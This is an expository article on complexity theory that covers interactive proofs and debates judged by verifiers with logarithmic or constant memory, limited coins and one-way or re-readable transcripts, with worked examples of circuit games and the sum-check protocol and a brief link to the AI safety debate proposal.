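# Interactive proofs and debates judged by verifiers with little memory or randomness

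## The players, the verifier and the resources it can lack

An interactive proof is a procedure in which a machine with limited resources, the verifier, decides a yes-or-no question with the help of a far more powerful but untrusted party, the prover. The prover always argues that the answer is yes. The verifier asks it questions, using coin tosses to make them unpredictable, and then accepts or rejects. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the model in 1985, and Babai independently proposed a closely related one the same year. A debate adds a second powerful party, the refuter, who argues that the answer is no.

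Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take, studies how hard a question such a verifier can settle. In the best-known results, the verifier has as much memory as it can fill in the time it has. Condon's *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* surveys a separate line of work that limits the memory to a few counters or less. That work is also relevant to a proposal in AI safety, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge who cannot hold the whole argument in mind.

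### Languages, machines and players

A decision problem asks the same yes-or-no question about every possible input, such as whether a word is a palindrome. Theorists write each input as a string of symbols and identify the problem with its language, the set of strings for which the answer is yes. The language of palindromes contains "abba" but not "abab". A string in the language is a yes-instance, and any other string is a no-instance. The length of the input is written n.

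The verifier is a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes tapes one cell at a time. In Condon's definition, it has a read-only input tape that it can read in both directions, a work tape that serves as its memory, a source of fair coin tosses, and a single cell that it shares with the prover. At certain points the verifier writes one symbol in that cell and the prover answers with one symbol. To send a string of bits, the verifier follows each bit with a 1 if more bits remain and a 0 if it was the last.

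If the prover could show the verifier a thousand symbols at once and leave them there, the verifier would gain a thousand extra cells of memory. In *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz limit messages to constant length to prevent this. In their model, the prover and the refuter take turns writing one symbol each on a tape called the transcript, which the verifier reads without sending the players any messages.

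The players have unlimited computing power. A prover is a function that takes the input and everything the verifier has sent so far and returns the next symbol, and this function need not be computable. Many older papers call the verifier Arthur and the prover Merlin, after the legendary king and his magician.

### What a small memory can hold

A configuration is everything that fixes a machine's next step: its state, the positions of its heads and the contents of its work tape. The input never changes, so it does not count. For a machine with |Q| states and s cells of work tape, each holding one of |Σ| symbols, Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, bounds the number of configurations by

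|Q| · n · s · |Σ|^s.

The factors count the states, the positions of the input head, the positions of the work head and the possible contents of the work tape.

A pointer to any position in an input of 1,000 symbols takes 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. On such an input, a verifier with 50 states and 10 binary work-tape cells has at most 50 · 1,000 · 10 · 1,024 configurations, or 512 million. With 1,000 cells, the work tape alone can hold about 10^301 different contents.

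Logarithmic space means O(log n) bits, enough for a fixed number of pointers into the input or counters up to n. With c · log n bits, the work tape has n^c possible contents, so the number of configurations grows only polynomially in n. An ordinary algorithm can therefore list all the configurations and work out what can happen from each one, a technique used in many proofs about small verifiers. A finite-state verifier, whose memory does not grow with the input, has even fewer configurations, at most a constant times the number of input head positions.

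### The yardsticks

Four classes of languages serve to measure what a verifier can do.

- P contains the languages that a machine can decide in a number of steps polynomial in n.
- NP contains the languages in which every yes-instance has a certificate of polynomial length that a machine can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the languages that a machine can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
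- EXPTIME contains the languages that a machine can decide in time 2^p(n) for some polynomial p.

Each class contains the one before it. P is strictly smaller than EXPTIME, so at least one of the three containments between them is strict, but according to the course notes *Space Complexity*, nobody has proved which. A verifier that can check all of EXPTIME is therefore provably more powerful than one that can check only P, but a verifier for PSPACE is more powerful than one for P only if the two classes differ. Katz lists that difference as a conjecture, though hardly anyone doubts it.

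PSPACE has a natural link to debates. One of its hardest problems is to decide whether a formula of the form "there is an x1 such that for every x2 there is an x3 ..." is true. Katz reads this as asking about a game with a limited number of turns in which both players see every move. The question is whether the first player has a move such that, whatever the second replies, the first has another move, and so on to a win. An NP certificate shows that a solution exists, but here the solution also has to hold up against an opponent.

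### When the verifier may err

A proof system for a language must be complete and sound. Completeness means that for every yes-instance, some prover makes the verifier accept with high probability. Soundness means that for every no-instance, no prover can make the verifier accept except with low probability. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, require the verifier to accept yes-instances with probability at least 2/3 and no-instances with probability at most 1/3, while Condon allows an error of 1/4 on either side. The exact thresholds matter little if the verifier can repeat the protocol and take the majority verdict, because its error then falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. They matter more when coin flips are scarce, because each repetition needs new ones.

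In a debate, on yes-instances the prover must have a strategy that wins with high probability against anything the refuter writes. On no-instances, the refuter must be able to defeat any strategy the prover uses.

A verifier can also fail by never halting. Strong error counts both wrong acceptance and failure to halt on a no-instance. Weak error counts only wrong acceptance, so a lying prover gains nothing by keeping the verifier running forever. Condon notes that the choice makes no difference for most classes but an enormous one for finite-state verifiers, so a theorem about a finite-state verifier is hard to interpret without knowing which convention it uses.

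### Five resources

The first two resources a verifier can lack are memory and time. They are separate because the verifier tosses coins. A deterministic machine working alone loops forever if it returns to an earlier configuration, so if it halts, it does so within as many steps as it has configurations. A machine that tosses coins can return to the same configuration many times and still leave it differently on the next visit. Condon therefore measures expected time, and a verifier with very little memory may benefit from a very long run.

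The number of random bits can also be limited. A verifier that tosses 20 coins has 2^20, or about a million, possible toss sequences, and one can examine its behaviour on each. In general, O(log n) tosses give only polynomially many sequences. Condon observes that such a verifier might as well toss all its coins at the start and then proceed deterministically.

Verifiers also differ in whether the players can see their coin tosses. Public coins are random bits that the players see as soon as the verifier tosses them, but not before, while private coins stay hidden. *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins* covers verifiers that hide some of their tosses and reveal the rest. If every toss is public, the prover can follow the verifier's computation step by step and always knows its exact configuration.

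Condon says the prover in that situation has "complete information", but later papers on debates use the phrase differently. Demirci and colleagues call a debate complete-information if the prover sees all of the refuter's messages, partial-information if it sees some of them, and zero-information if it sees none. They compare the prover to a deaf debater who learns only what the opponent chooses to write on a board. The refuter sees everything the prover writes in all three cases. These definitions don't specify whether the players see the coins, so a debate can have complete information in this later sense while the verifier keeps every toss secret. From here on, "complete information" refers only to the refuter's messages.

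The last resource is access to the transcript. The verifier of Demirci and colleagues has a one-way transcript, which it reads once from beginning to end, so it must choose what to store as it reads. Other models give the verifier a re-readable transcript, in which it can look up any position at any time. A verifier with logarithmic memory could then store a pointer to a passage instead of the passage itself.

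### What a verifier with ample memory can do

Interaction adds no power if the verifier runs in polynomial time and has no random coins. The prover can predict every question, so it can write out the entire conversation in advance and hand it over as a certificate. Arora and Barak use this argument to prove that interactive proofs without coins exist for exactly the languages in NP.

Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, proved that a polynomial-time verifier with coins can check exactly the languages in PSPACE (IP is the class of languages with such proofs). *Lecture Notes 22*, from a university course, dates Nisan's earlier result with several provers to 27 November 1989, the single-prover version by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan to 13 December, and Shamir's theorem to 26 December.

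IP is contained in PSPACE, and this is the easy half of the proof that the two are equal. The conversation has polynomial length, so a machine with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation one at a time, reusing the same memory, and compute the best chance of acceptance that any prover could achieve.

The other half relies on the sum-check protocol, which is easiest to follow on a counting problem. Suppose the prover claims to know how many assignments of true and false satisfy a logical formula. The verifier first turns the formula into a polynomial that takes the same values when 0 stands for false and 1 for true: "x and y" becomes XY, "not x" becomes 1 − X, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y). The number of satisfying assignments is then the sum of the polynomial over all inputs of 0s and 1s.

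The formula "x or y" has 3 satisfying assignments. All arithmetic takes place modulo a prime, say 101. The verifier asks for the polynomial in X that remains after summing over Y, and an honest prover sends X + 1. The verifier evaluates it at 0 and 1 and checks that the results, 1 and 2, add up to 3. A prover who claims a count of 4 has to send a different polynomial, such as the constant 2, which passes the same test because 2 + 2 = 4. The verifier then picks a random number a from 0 to 100 and computes the sum over Y at X = a itself. The true value is a + 1 and the dishonest prover's polynomial gives 2, so the verifier misses the lie only if a = 1. No other false polynomial is more likely to pass, because two different polynomials of degree at most 1 agree in at most one point.

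With more variables, the protocol repeats the step, fixing one variable at a random value each time, until the verifier can check the last claim unaided. For n variables, degree d and a prime p larger than 2^n, a lying prover goes undetected with probability at most about dn/p. To cover all of PSPACE, not just counting, the protocol must also handle "for every", which uses products instead of sums and would double the degree at each step. Arora and Barak rewrite the formula so that the degree never exceeds 2.

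All of this works with public coins, but the verifier needs a lot of memory. In the last step of the counting protocol, it evaluates the polynomial at all the random values it has chosen, so it must store them until then. A formula with 100 variables requires 100 values of at least 100 bits each, or at least 10,000 bits in total, whereas a pointer into the formula might need only a dozen. The protocol in the conference version of Shamir's paper, *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)* (1990), uses only logarithmic workspace, but the verifier must be able to re-read its random bits.

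The second baseline concerns secrecy, which seems indispensable in the standard example. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the vertices of one yields the other. A prover can convince a verifier that two graphs are not isomorphic by passing a test. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs at random, shuffles its vertex numbers and asks the prover which graph it was. If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always tell. If they are, the shuffled graph doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the prover is right half the time. A prover who could see the verifier's random choice would pass every time, even when the graphs are isomorphic.

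Goldwasser and Sipser nevertheless proved in 1986 that secrecy adds no power here. In the form that Babai and Moran (1988) cite, any private-coin proof with t messages has a public-coin counterpart with t + 2 messages. The public-coin proof replaces the blind test with an estimate of a set's size. The set contains every graph that can be obtained by renumbering either of the two graphs. If each has m vertices and no symmetries, the set contains 2 · m! graphs when the two are not isomorphic and m! when they are (a small adjustment handles symmetric graphs). The verifier openly draws a random hash function, which maps graphs to short strings, and a random target string. It then asks the prover for a graph in the set that hashes to the target, together with the renumbering that proves it belongs. The larger set contains such a graph noticeably more often, so repeated trials distinguish the two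 cases. Seeing the coins does not help the prover, because it cannot produce such a graph when the set contains none.

According to *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (2021), the conversion to public coins increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. The prover's time doesn't count as a resource in this model, but the verifier's memory does, and the verifier has to store its hash function while it receives the answer. In Arora and Barak's construction, that function takes longer to describe than a graph does.

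Both theorems rely on a verifier that can store strings at least as long as its input. Neither proof works unchanged if the verifier has room for only a few pointers or a fixed number of bits. The theorems therefore leave open whether such a verifier can still check all of PSPACE, and whether letting the players see its coins still makes no difference.

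## A verifier with logarithmic memory and no coins

If the verifier tosses no coins, the input and the players' messages determine its verdict. According to Kolla's *Computational Complexity. Lecture 10*, such a verifier with logarithmic memory can check exactly the languages in NL when it faces a prover alone and reads the prover's certificate once. The standard example is deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one given vertex to another. The prover lists the vertices on the path, and the verifier remembers only the latest one and checks that an edge leads from it to the next. NL is contained in P, but nobody knows whether the two are equal. With a refuter added, the verifier can decide exactly the languages in P.

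### Alternating machines

The proof uses alternating machines, which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer defined in *Alternation* (1981). An alternating machine is a Turing machine that may have several possible next steps. Each of its states is accepting, rejecting, existential or universal. A configuration in an existential state leads to acceptance if at least one of its possible successors does, and a configuration in a universal state does so only if all of its successors do. The machine accepts the input if its initial configuration leads to acceptance.

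These rules describe a game in which the prover chooses the next step in existential states and the refuter chooses it in universal states. Demirci and colleagues show that this game is equivalent to a complete-information debate before a deterministic verifier. To turn an alternating machine into a debate, they assign a symbol to each possible step. The verifier simulates the machine, and at each choice it reads the next symbol of the transcript and takes the corresponding step. A player who writes a symbol that stands for no legal step loses at once. To turn a debate into an alternating machine, they have the machine simulate the verifier and choose the prover's symbols in existential states and the refuter's in universal states. Neither conversion changes memory or time by more than a constant factor.

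The verifier in this construction can read the transcript one way, because it uses each symbol only as it arrives. Debates with hidden messages can be much more powerful.

### Why the verifier can decide no more than P

A verifier with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many configurations, so an ordinary algorithm can work out who wins without hearing any debate. It lists all the configurations, marks the accepting ones 1 and the rejecting ones 0, and leaves the others blank. Then it goes through the blank ones repeatedly and applies two rules:

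- If it is the prover's turn, the configuration gets a 1 as soon as one successor has a 1, and a 0 once all successors have a 0.
- If it is the refuter's turn, the configuration gets a 0 as soon as one successor has a 0, and a 1 once all successors have a 1.

The algorithm stops when a full pass changes nothing, and it accepts the input if the initial configuration has a 1. With N configurations, at most N passes can fill in a blank. *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information* (Reif and Peterson, 1981) uses a close variant and bounds its total running time by a constant times N³. Since N is polynomial in the length of the input, so is N³.

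The marks are correct because the prover can follow them. From a configuration marked 1, the prover can always move to one that received its 1 earlier, and any move by the refuter also leads to one that received its 1 earlier. The game therefore reaches an accepting configuration within N moves. The prover needs no record of earlier moves to play this way. Reif and Peterson prove this in general for games in which the players see everything: if a winning strategy exists, there is also one that depends only on the current position. (If some moves were random, each configuration would need a probability of winning instead of a 0 or a 1.)

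Some configurations may stay blank. Suppose that from configuration P the prover can move to a rejecting configuration or to R, where it is the refuter's turn. From R, the refuter can move to an accepting configuration or back to P. Each player avoids losing by moving to the other's configuration, so the game never ends and both P and R stay blank. A blank counts against the prover, who has to force acceptance. Chandra and colleagues also show how to remove such loops by adding a counter that makes the machine reject after as many steps as the original machine has configurations. A prover who can win can do so before then, and the counter needs only O(log n) bits.

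### A walk down a circuit

To show that the verifier can decide everything in P, we need a way for the players to debate a long calculation when the verifier can remember almost none of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable game on Boolean circuits, adapted from earlier work by Karchmer and Wigderson. A Boolean circuit computes a bit from input bits using gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both values it reads are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

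The game starts at the output gate, which the prover claims is 1 and the refuter claims is 0. At an AND gate, the refuter chooses which of the gate's two inputs to move to, because a single 0 input makes the gate 0. At an OR gate, the prover chooses, because a single 1 input makes the gate 1. When the players reach an input bit, the verifier looks it up and accepts if it is 1.

The following circuit has four input bits, x1 to x4, and six gates. G6 is the output gate.

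| Gate | Computes | Who moves | Value on input 1101 | Value on input 0110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | x1 AND x2 | Refuter | 1 | 0 |
| G2 | x2 AND x3 | Refuter | 0 | 1 |
| G3 | x3 AND x4 | Refuter | 0 | 0 |
| G4 | G1 OR G2 | Prover | 1 | 1 |
| G5 | G2 OR G3 | Prover | 0 | 1 |
| G6 | G4 AND G5 | Refuter | 0 | 1 |

On input 1101 the output is 0, so the refuter should win. The game goes as follows:

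1. At G6, the refuter moves to G5, which is 0.
2. At G5, the prover has to choose between G2 and G3, which are both 0, and moves to G2.
3. At G2, the refuter moves to x3.
4. The verifier finds that x3 is 0 and rejects.

The prover would still have lost if it had moved to G3 in step 2, because G3 also reads x3. But if the refuter had moved to G4 in step 1, the prover could have answered with G1, whose inputs are both 1, and the verifier would have accepted a false claim. The verdict is reliable only if the player with the true claim plays well.

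On input 0110 the output is 1. The refuter can start with G4 or G5, but the prover answers with G2 either way. G2 reads x2 and x3, which are both 1, so the verifier accepts.

The same reasoning works for any circuit of AND and OR gates. If the current gate is 1, the prover can keep the value at 1. At an OR gate, at least one input is 1 and the prover picks it; at an AND gate, both inputs are 1, so the refuter's choice doesn't matter. Similarly, if the current gate is 0, the refuter can keep the value at 0. The input bit at the end therefore equals the output gate's value, provided the player with the true claim makes no mistake.

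The verifier stores only the number of the current gate and never calculates the gate's value. The number takes 3 bits for this circuit and 20 bits for a circuit with a million gates. If the circuit has NOT gates, the verifier needs one more bit in total. Passing a NOT gate reverses the claims, so the players swap roles, and the extra bit records whether they have swapped an odd number of times. Chandra and colleagues use the same trick to remove negation from alternating machines.

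### From circuits to every problem in P

A circuit handles inputs of only one length, and the verifier must work out how the circuit's gates connect without storing a diagram. The original proof by Chandra and colleagues solves both problems by using the record of a computation as the circuit.

Chandra and colleagues first convert any machine that decides a language in polynomial time to a single-tape machine, which at worst roughly squares the running time. Each configuration of the new machine fits on one row of symbols, made up of a left-edge marker, the tape's contents and a symbol for the state next to the cell that the machine is reading. Placing these rows under each other in time order gives a grid. Since the machine changes only the part of the tape around its head, four neighbouring symbols in one row determine each symbol in the next.

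The debate runs backwards through this grid:

1. The prover names a row t and a position j and claims that the accepting state appears there.
2. The prover writes down four symbols and claims that they are the ones in row t − 1 that determine the symbol at position j.
3. The verifier applies the machine's rule to the four symbols. If they don't produce the claimed symbol, it rejects.
4. The refuter picks one of the four symbols as false. This symbol becomes the new claim, and the players return to step 2 with t reduced by 1.
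5. When the claim concerns row 0, the verifier checks it against the input.

The verifier can also check any claim about the left edge at once, because every row starts with the same marker.

If the machine accepts the input, the prover can tell the truth throughout and pass every check. If the machine does not accept, the prover's first claim is false. The four symbols given to support a false claim cannot all be true, because four true symbols produce the true symbol below them. The refuter picks a false one each time until the prover makes a false claim about row 0, which the verifier detects.

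The verifier stores t, j and a few symbols. On an input of 1,000 symbols, a machine that takes n² steps produces a grid with a million rows and about 10^12 symbols, but t and j take only 20 bits each. The debate may still last a million rounds. The debate and the marking algorithm together prove that alternating logarithmic space equals P.

The refuter helps only if the turn passes back and forth many times. Chandra and colleagues show that if the turn changes hands at most k times, for a fixed k, a deterministic machine with O((log n)²) bits of memory can decide the language alone. A later theorem, proved in Kolla's lecture, tightens this limit by showing that NL contains the complement of each of its languages, so a verifier that can check proofs of "yes" can also check proofs of "no". Debates with a fixed number of turn changes therefore decide only languages in NL, which the prover can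 handle without the refuter.

### What changes with polynomial time

Chandra and colleagues also prove that alternating machines that run in polynomial time, and so use at most polynomial memory, decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. One half of the proof uses the same kind of search that shows IP is contained in PSPACE, but through all possible plays of the game.

In the other half, the players debate a computation that uses polynomial memory but may take exponentially many steps. The prover claims that the computation reaches an accepting configuration, and writes down the configuration halfway through. The refuter chooses which half to dispute. The prover then writes down the midpoint of that half, and they continue until only a single step is in dispute. A computation of 2^100 steps takes about 100 rounds. However, the verifier has to compare whole configurations, and each can be longer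 than the input. In the grid debate, the players dispute one symbol at a time, so a few pointers are enough.

The game on formulas with "there is" and "for every" is a simpler example of a debate that reaches PSPACE. The prover sets the "there is" variables, the refuter sets the "for every" variables, and the prover wins if the formula ends up true. Consider this statement:

There is an x1 such that for every x2 there is an x3 with (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3) and (not x2 or not x3).

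The prover sets x1 to true, waits for the refuter to choose x2, and then gives x3 the opposite value to x2, which makes all three brackets true. If the prover had to set x3 before the refuter chose x2, the refuter could give x2 the same value as x3 and make one of the last two brackets false. The winner can therefore depend on the order of moves as well as on the formula.

*AI safety via debate* (2018) uses this theorem as an analogy for debates between AI systems. A polynomial-time judge who answers alone can handle P, one who checks a single answer can handle NP, and one who hears polynomially many rounds of debate can handle PSPACE. The judge of such a debate has enough time and memory to go over all of it.

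### Hearing the debate once or looking back

In the formula game, the players write only one bit per variable. A polynomial-time verifier can copy these bits and evaluate the formula, but a verifier with logarithmic memory cannot store them all, so its power depends on whether it can reread the transcript.

When the prover has no opponent, Kolla notes that letting the verifier move back and forth over the certificate raises the class from NL to NP. For example, the certificate can be a truth assignment to the variables of a formula. The verifier checks the formula one clause at a time and looks up each variable's value when it needs it.

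The same method works for a debate. The formula can always be written as brackets joined by "and", with at most three variables in each. Once the players have set all the variables, the verifier goes through the brackets in order, looking up each variable's value in the transcript. It rejects if it finds a bracket that none of the variables makes true, and accepts if it reaches the end without finding one. For a formula with 1,000 variables and 5,000 brackets, it needs 14 bits to mark its place among the up to 15,000 occurrences of variables and 10 bits to point into the transcript, plus a little working space.

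This covers every language in PSPACE, because a machine with logarithmic memory can translate any question in PSPACE into such a formula. The formula is too long to store, but the verifier can recompute any symbol of it when needed. The verifier cannot decide anything beyond PSPACE. With a transcript of polynomial length, it has polynomially many configurations and halts in polynomial time, so an alternating machine can generate the transcript and run the verifier on it in polynomial time.

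A deterministic verifier with logarithmic memory can decide exactly P if it can read the debate only once, and exactly PSPACE if it can re-read a polynomially long transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that in the re-readable case, a verifier that can jump to any position needs to read only O(log n) bits of the input and transcript.

The prover cannot make up for a one-way transcript by repeating all the variable settings before each bracket, because a dishonest prover could change a value between repetitions. The refuter would notice and object, but the verifier could not tell who was right, because it would no longer have the earlier value. More elaborate protocols cannot solve this problem for all of PSPACE unless P = PSPACE.

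### Constant memory

A verifier with constant memory can decide only the regular languages, even with a complete-information debate, and a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise those without help from any player by reading the input once from left to right. Demirci and colleagues cite this limit on debates for verifiers that can move back and forth over the input.

The reason is easiest to see for a verifier with k states that reads the input in one direction. Each ending of the input determines a list of k yes-or-no entries, which record for each state whether the prover would win if the verifier were in that state with only that ending left to read. The list for an ending one symbol longer follows from the previous list and the added symbol. A machine that reads the input backwards can therefore determine the winner by keeping track of the list, which takes only 2^k states.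 A machine that reads forwards cannot compute the list for input it has not yet read, so it has to track how the outcome depends on that list. Chandra and colleagues show that 2^(2^k) states are enough. For k = 5, that is 32 states backwards and about 4.3 billion forwards, but neither number depends on the length of the input.

The language of palindromes is not regular, because a machine that reads a word once has to remember the first half to compare it with the second. A deterministic finite-state verifier therefore cannot decide this language by judging a complete-information debate. The circuit walk also fails, because the number of the current gate no longer fits in memory. Extra input heads can replace the missing memory, since the position of a head serves as a pointer. Demirci and colleagues cite a theorem that finite-state verifiers with several heads can again decide every language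 in P, although the number of heads they need depends on the language.

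## Logarithmic memory and coins the prover can see

Without coins, a verifier with logarithmic memory needs a refuter to check all of P. Condon proves that with public coins and only a prover, such a verifier can check exactly the languages in P. If the coins are hidden from the prover, it can check all of EXPTIME.

### Why the verifier can check no more than P

The prover sees every coin toss, so it always knows the verifier's configuration. The chance of acceptance from then on depends only on that configuration and the prover's later choices, so the prover gains nothing by remembering the earlier conversation. Such a system is called a Markov decision process, which moves from state to state, sometimes at random and sometimes as a single decision-maker chooses. The states here are the verifier's configurations, and there are only polynomially many.

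Let p(i) be the highest chance of acceptance that any prover can achieve from configuration i. Condon uses these equations:

- If i is accepting, p(i) = 1. If i is rejecting, p(i) = 0.
- If the verifier tosses a coin at i and moves to j or k, then p(i) = ½(p(j) + p(k)).
- If the prover chooses between j and k, then p(i) = max{p(j), p(k)}.

Consider a verifier with four configurations besides the accepting and rejecting ones:

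- At A, the prover chooses B or C.
- At B, a coin decides between accepting and rejecting.
- At C, a coin decides between accepting and moving to D.
- At D, a coin decides between returning to A and rejecting.

B has value ½. The other three values depend on each other circularly, so no algorithm can compute them one at a time. Suppose the prover always chooses C. Then p(A) = p(C) = ½(1 + p(D)) and p(D) = ½p(A), which gives p(A) = ½ + ¼p(A), or p(A) = 2/3. This is higher than B's value of ½, so C is the right choice, and D has value 1/3.

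With thousands of configurations, there are far too many combinations of choices to try. Linear programming, which finds the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints, avoids the search. Each maximum becomes two inequalities. Writing a, b, c and d for the four values, the task is to minimise a + b + c + d subject to

a ≥ b, a ≥ c, b ≥ ½, c ≥ ½(1 + d), d ≥ ½a.

Numbers that satisfy these constraints are never lower than the prover's true chances, and minimising their sum makes them equal to those chances. In the example, the constraints imply a ≥ ½ + ¼a, so a is at least 2/3. The program has one variable per configuration, and Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time. The algorithm accepts the input if the value of the initial configuration is above ½.

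The equations can have more than one solution if a run can go on forever. For example, if the prover could move from a configuration either back to itself or to a rejecting one, the equation would be p = max{p, 0}, which every p from 0 to 1 satisfies. Condon rules out endless runs by having the verifier toss polynomially many extra coins after each step and reject if they all come up heads. With 1,000 extra coins, this happens with probability 2^−1000 per step, so it hardly affects a run of a million steps, but it eventually ends every run.

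### Coins in place of the refuter

Condon shows that the verifier can check everything in P by simulating an alternating machine with logarithmic memory. The verifier flips coins to make the refuter's choices, which the circuit walk from the previous section can illustrate.

On input 1101, the six-gate circuit outputs 0, so the prover's claim is false. The refuter wins by making two correct choices, G5 at the start and x3 at the end. Two coin tosses make both choices correctly with probability ¼. One game is not enough, because the prover still wins with probability ¾ despite its false claim.

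The verifier therefore plays the game repeatedly and rejects as soon as the prover loses. Each time the prover wins, the verifier tosses four more coins and accepts if all four are heads. On input 0110, where the claim is true, the prover never loses and the verifier accepts after 16 games on average. On input 1101, where the claim is false, the verifier rejects after each game with probability 16/64 and accepts with probability 3/64. It therefore ends up accepting the false claim with probability 3/19, or about 16%.

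If the refuter needs t correct choices, random tosses make all of them with probability at least 2^−t. The verifier then uses t + 2 coins to decide when to stop, and it accepts a false claim at most one time in five. Counting the coins takes only logarithmic memory. But checking a true claim takes about 2^(t+2) games, which for t = 100 is about 5 · 10^30, or more than 100 trillion years at a billion games per second.

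### When the verifier must also be fast

Condon's survey from the early 1990s called it an "intriguing open question" whether the verifier could still check all of P in polynomial time. Fortnow and Sipser had shown that it could do so for LOGCFL, the class of languages that a machine with logarithmic memory can translate into questions about context-free grammars. These grammars describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

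Fortnow and Lund (1993), in *Interactive proof systems and alternating time-space complexity*, extended this to NC. This class contains the problems that polynomially many processors working in parallel can solve in time (log n)^k for some constant k. Their general theorem turns an alternating machine with memory s and running time t into a public-coin verifier with memory of order

s · log t / log s.

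For NC, s is log n and t is a power of log n, so log t and log s differ only by a constant factor and the verifier needs O(log n) bits. For P, t is polynomial in n, and the bound becomes (log n)² / log log n. For an input of a million symbols, ignoring constant factors, that is about 92 bits for P, compared with 20 for NC.

In *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of a 2008 conference paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum reduced the memory needed for P to O(log n) with a polynomial-time verifier. They present this as settling the question. Their honest prover also runs in polynomial time, whereas Fortnow and Lund's takes superpolynomial time even for NC.

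These protocols avoid exponentially many repetitions by encoding the computation so that a single wrong value affects almost every place the verifier might look. The prover and verifier use the sum-check protocol to work with this encoding.

### The sum-check protocol in full

The two-variable example in the first section needed only one random value. With three variables, the claim passes through several rounds before the verifier can check it.

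Take f(x, y, z) = xy + 2yz + 3xz, with arithmetic modulo 101. Its values at the eight combinations of 0s and 1s add up to 12. An honest exchange could go like this:

1. The prover sums over y and z, leaves x open and sends 8x + 2. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 10, add up to 12. It draws x = 7 at random and gets 58.
2. The prover must now show that the sum over y and z with x = 7 is 58. It sends 16y + 21, whose values 21 and 37 add up to 58. The verifier draws y = 4 and gets 85.
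3. The prover sends 29z + 28, whose values 28 and 57 add up to 85. The verifier draws z = 2 and gets 86.
4. The verifier calculates f(7, 4, 2) = 28 + 16 + 42 = 86 itself and accepts.

A prover who claims that the sum is 13 can pass the check in every round by sending false polynomials:

| Round | True polynomial | False polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Random value | True result | False result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
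| 1 | 8x + 2 | 9x + 2 | 2 + 11 = 13 | x = 7 | 58 | 65 |
| 2 | 16y + 21 | 17y + 24 | 24 + 41 = 65 | y = 4 | 85 | 92 |
| 3 | 29z + 28 | 30z + 31 | 31 + 61 = 92 | z = 2 | 86 | 91 |

The prover ends up claiming that f(7, 4, 2) is 91. The verifier computes 86 and rejects. The lie would have survived if the verifier had drawn x = 0 in round 1, where the true and false polynomials agree. The chance of drawing such a point is at most 1/101 in each round, so the lie survives all three rounds with probability at most 3/101.

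The error bound from the first section also holds in any finite field F, a number system like the integers modulo a prime. For a polynomial in m variables with degree at most d in each, the bound is md/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the security of a generalised version of the protocol in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof.

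After each round, the verifier can discard the polynomial it just received, but it must keep the latest result and all the random values. These take about m · log |F| bits, so the protocol fits in logarithmic memory only if it has few variables or a small field.

### One layer of a circuit at a time

Goldwasser and colleagues apply sum-check to a circuit of addition and multiplication gates arranged in layers, with the output in layer 0. They label each gate with m symbols from a small set H, then extend the gate values in layer i to a low-degree polynomial V_i over a larger field F. V_i equals each gate's value at that gate's label and is also defined at all other points. Changing one gate value changes V_i at almost every point, because two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree. Checking V_i at a random point therefore reveals an error with high probability, whereas a random walk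 down the circuit would probably miss it.

The value of gate p in layer i − 1 depends on the gates it reads from layer i:

V_{i−1}(p) = Σ [ add_i(p, u, w) · (V_i(u) + V_i(w)) + mult_i(p, u, w) · V_i(u) · V_i(w) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of gates u and w. The function add_i is 1 if p adds u and w, and 0 otherwise, and mult_i does the same for multiplication. At points that aren't gate labels, V_{i−1} is a weighted sum of these gate values, so sum-check must also run over p, for a total of 3m variables.

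The prover starts with a claim about the output gate. For each layer, the protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover claims that V_{i−1} has the value r at a point z.
2. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about a single term of the sum at random points. To check that term, the verifier needs the values of V_i at two points, u and w.
3. The prover states both values, and the verifier checks that they produce the claimed term.
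4. The prover sends a polynomial that describes V_i along the line through u and w. The verifier checks it against the two stated values and picks a random point on the line. The polynomial's value there becomes the claim for the next layer.

Without step 4, the number of claims would double at every layer and pass a million after 20 layers. The one claim left at the end is about the polynomial that extends the input, and the verifier checks it by evaluating that polynomial itself. If the circuit has D layers and the extensions of add_i and mult_i have degree at most δ in each variable, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 7mDδ/|F|.

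The verifier also needs the values of add_i and mult_i, but it cannot store the circuit. For languages in NL, Goldwasser and colleagues build circuits so regular that the verifier can compute these values itself. For languages in P, a machine with logarithmic memory can generate the circuit, so such a machine can also determine how its gates connect. The prover supplies the values and proves them correct with the protocol for NL.

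### Fitting the protocol into logarithmic memory

Between layers, the verifier stores only the layer number i, the point z and the claimed value r. Within a layer, it also stores up to 3m random field elements, so the memory it needs depends on how it labels the gates.

Suppose a circuit has 1,000 layers of about a million (2^20) gates each, and a false claim may survive with probability at most 1/100. If each symbol is one bit, a label has 20 symbols and the error bound requires a field with at least 14 million elements. The verifier then stores 60 values of 24 bits each, or 1,440 bits. If each symbol can take 1,024 values, a label has only two symbols. The higher degree requires a field with at least 1.4 billion elements, and the field's size must also be a power of 1,024, so each element takes 40 bits. But the verifier stores only six values, or 240 bits.

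Goldwasser and colleagues make H at least as large as the number of layers and keep |F| polynomial in |H|. The total is then O(log n) bits for any polynomial-size circuit, however many layers it has.

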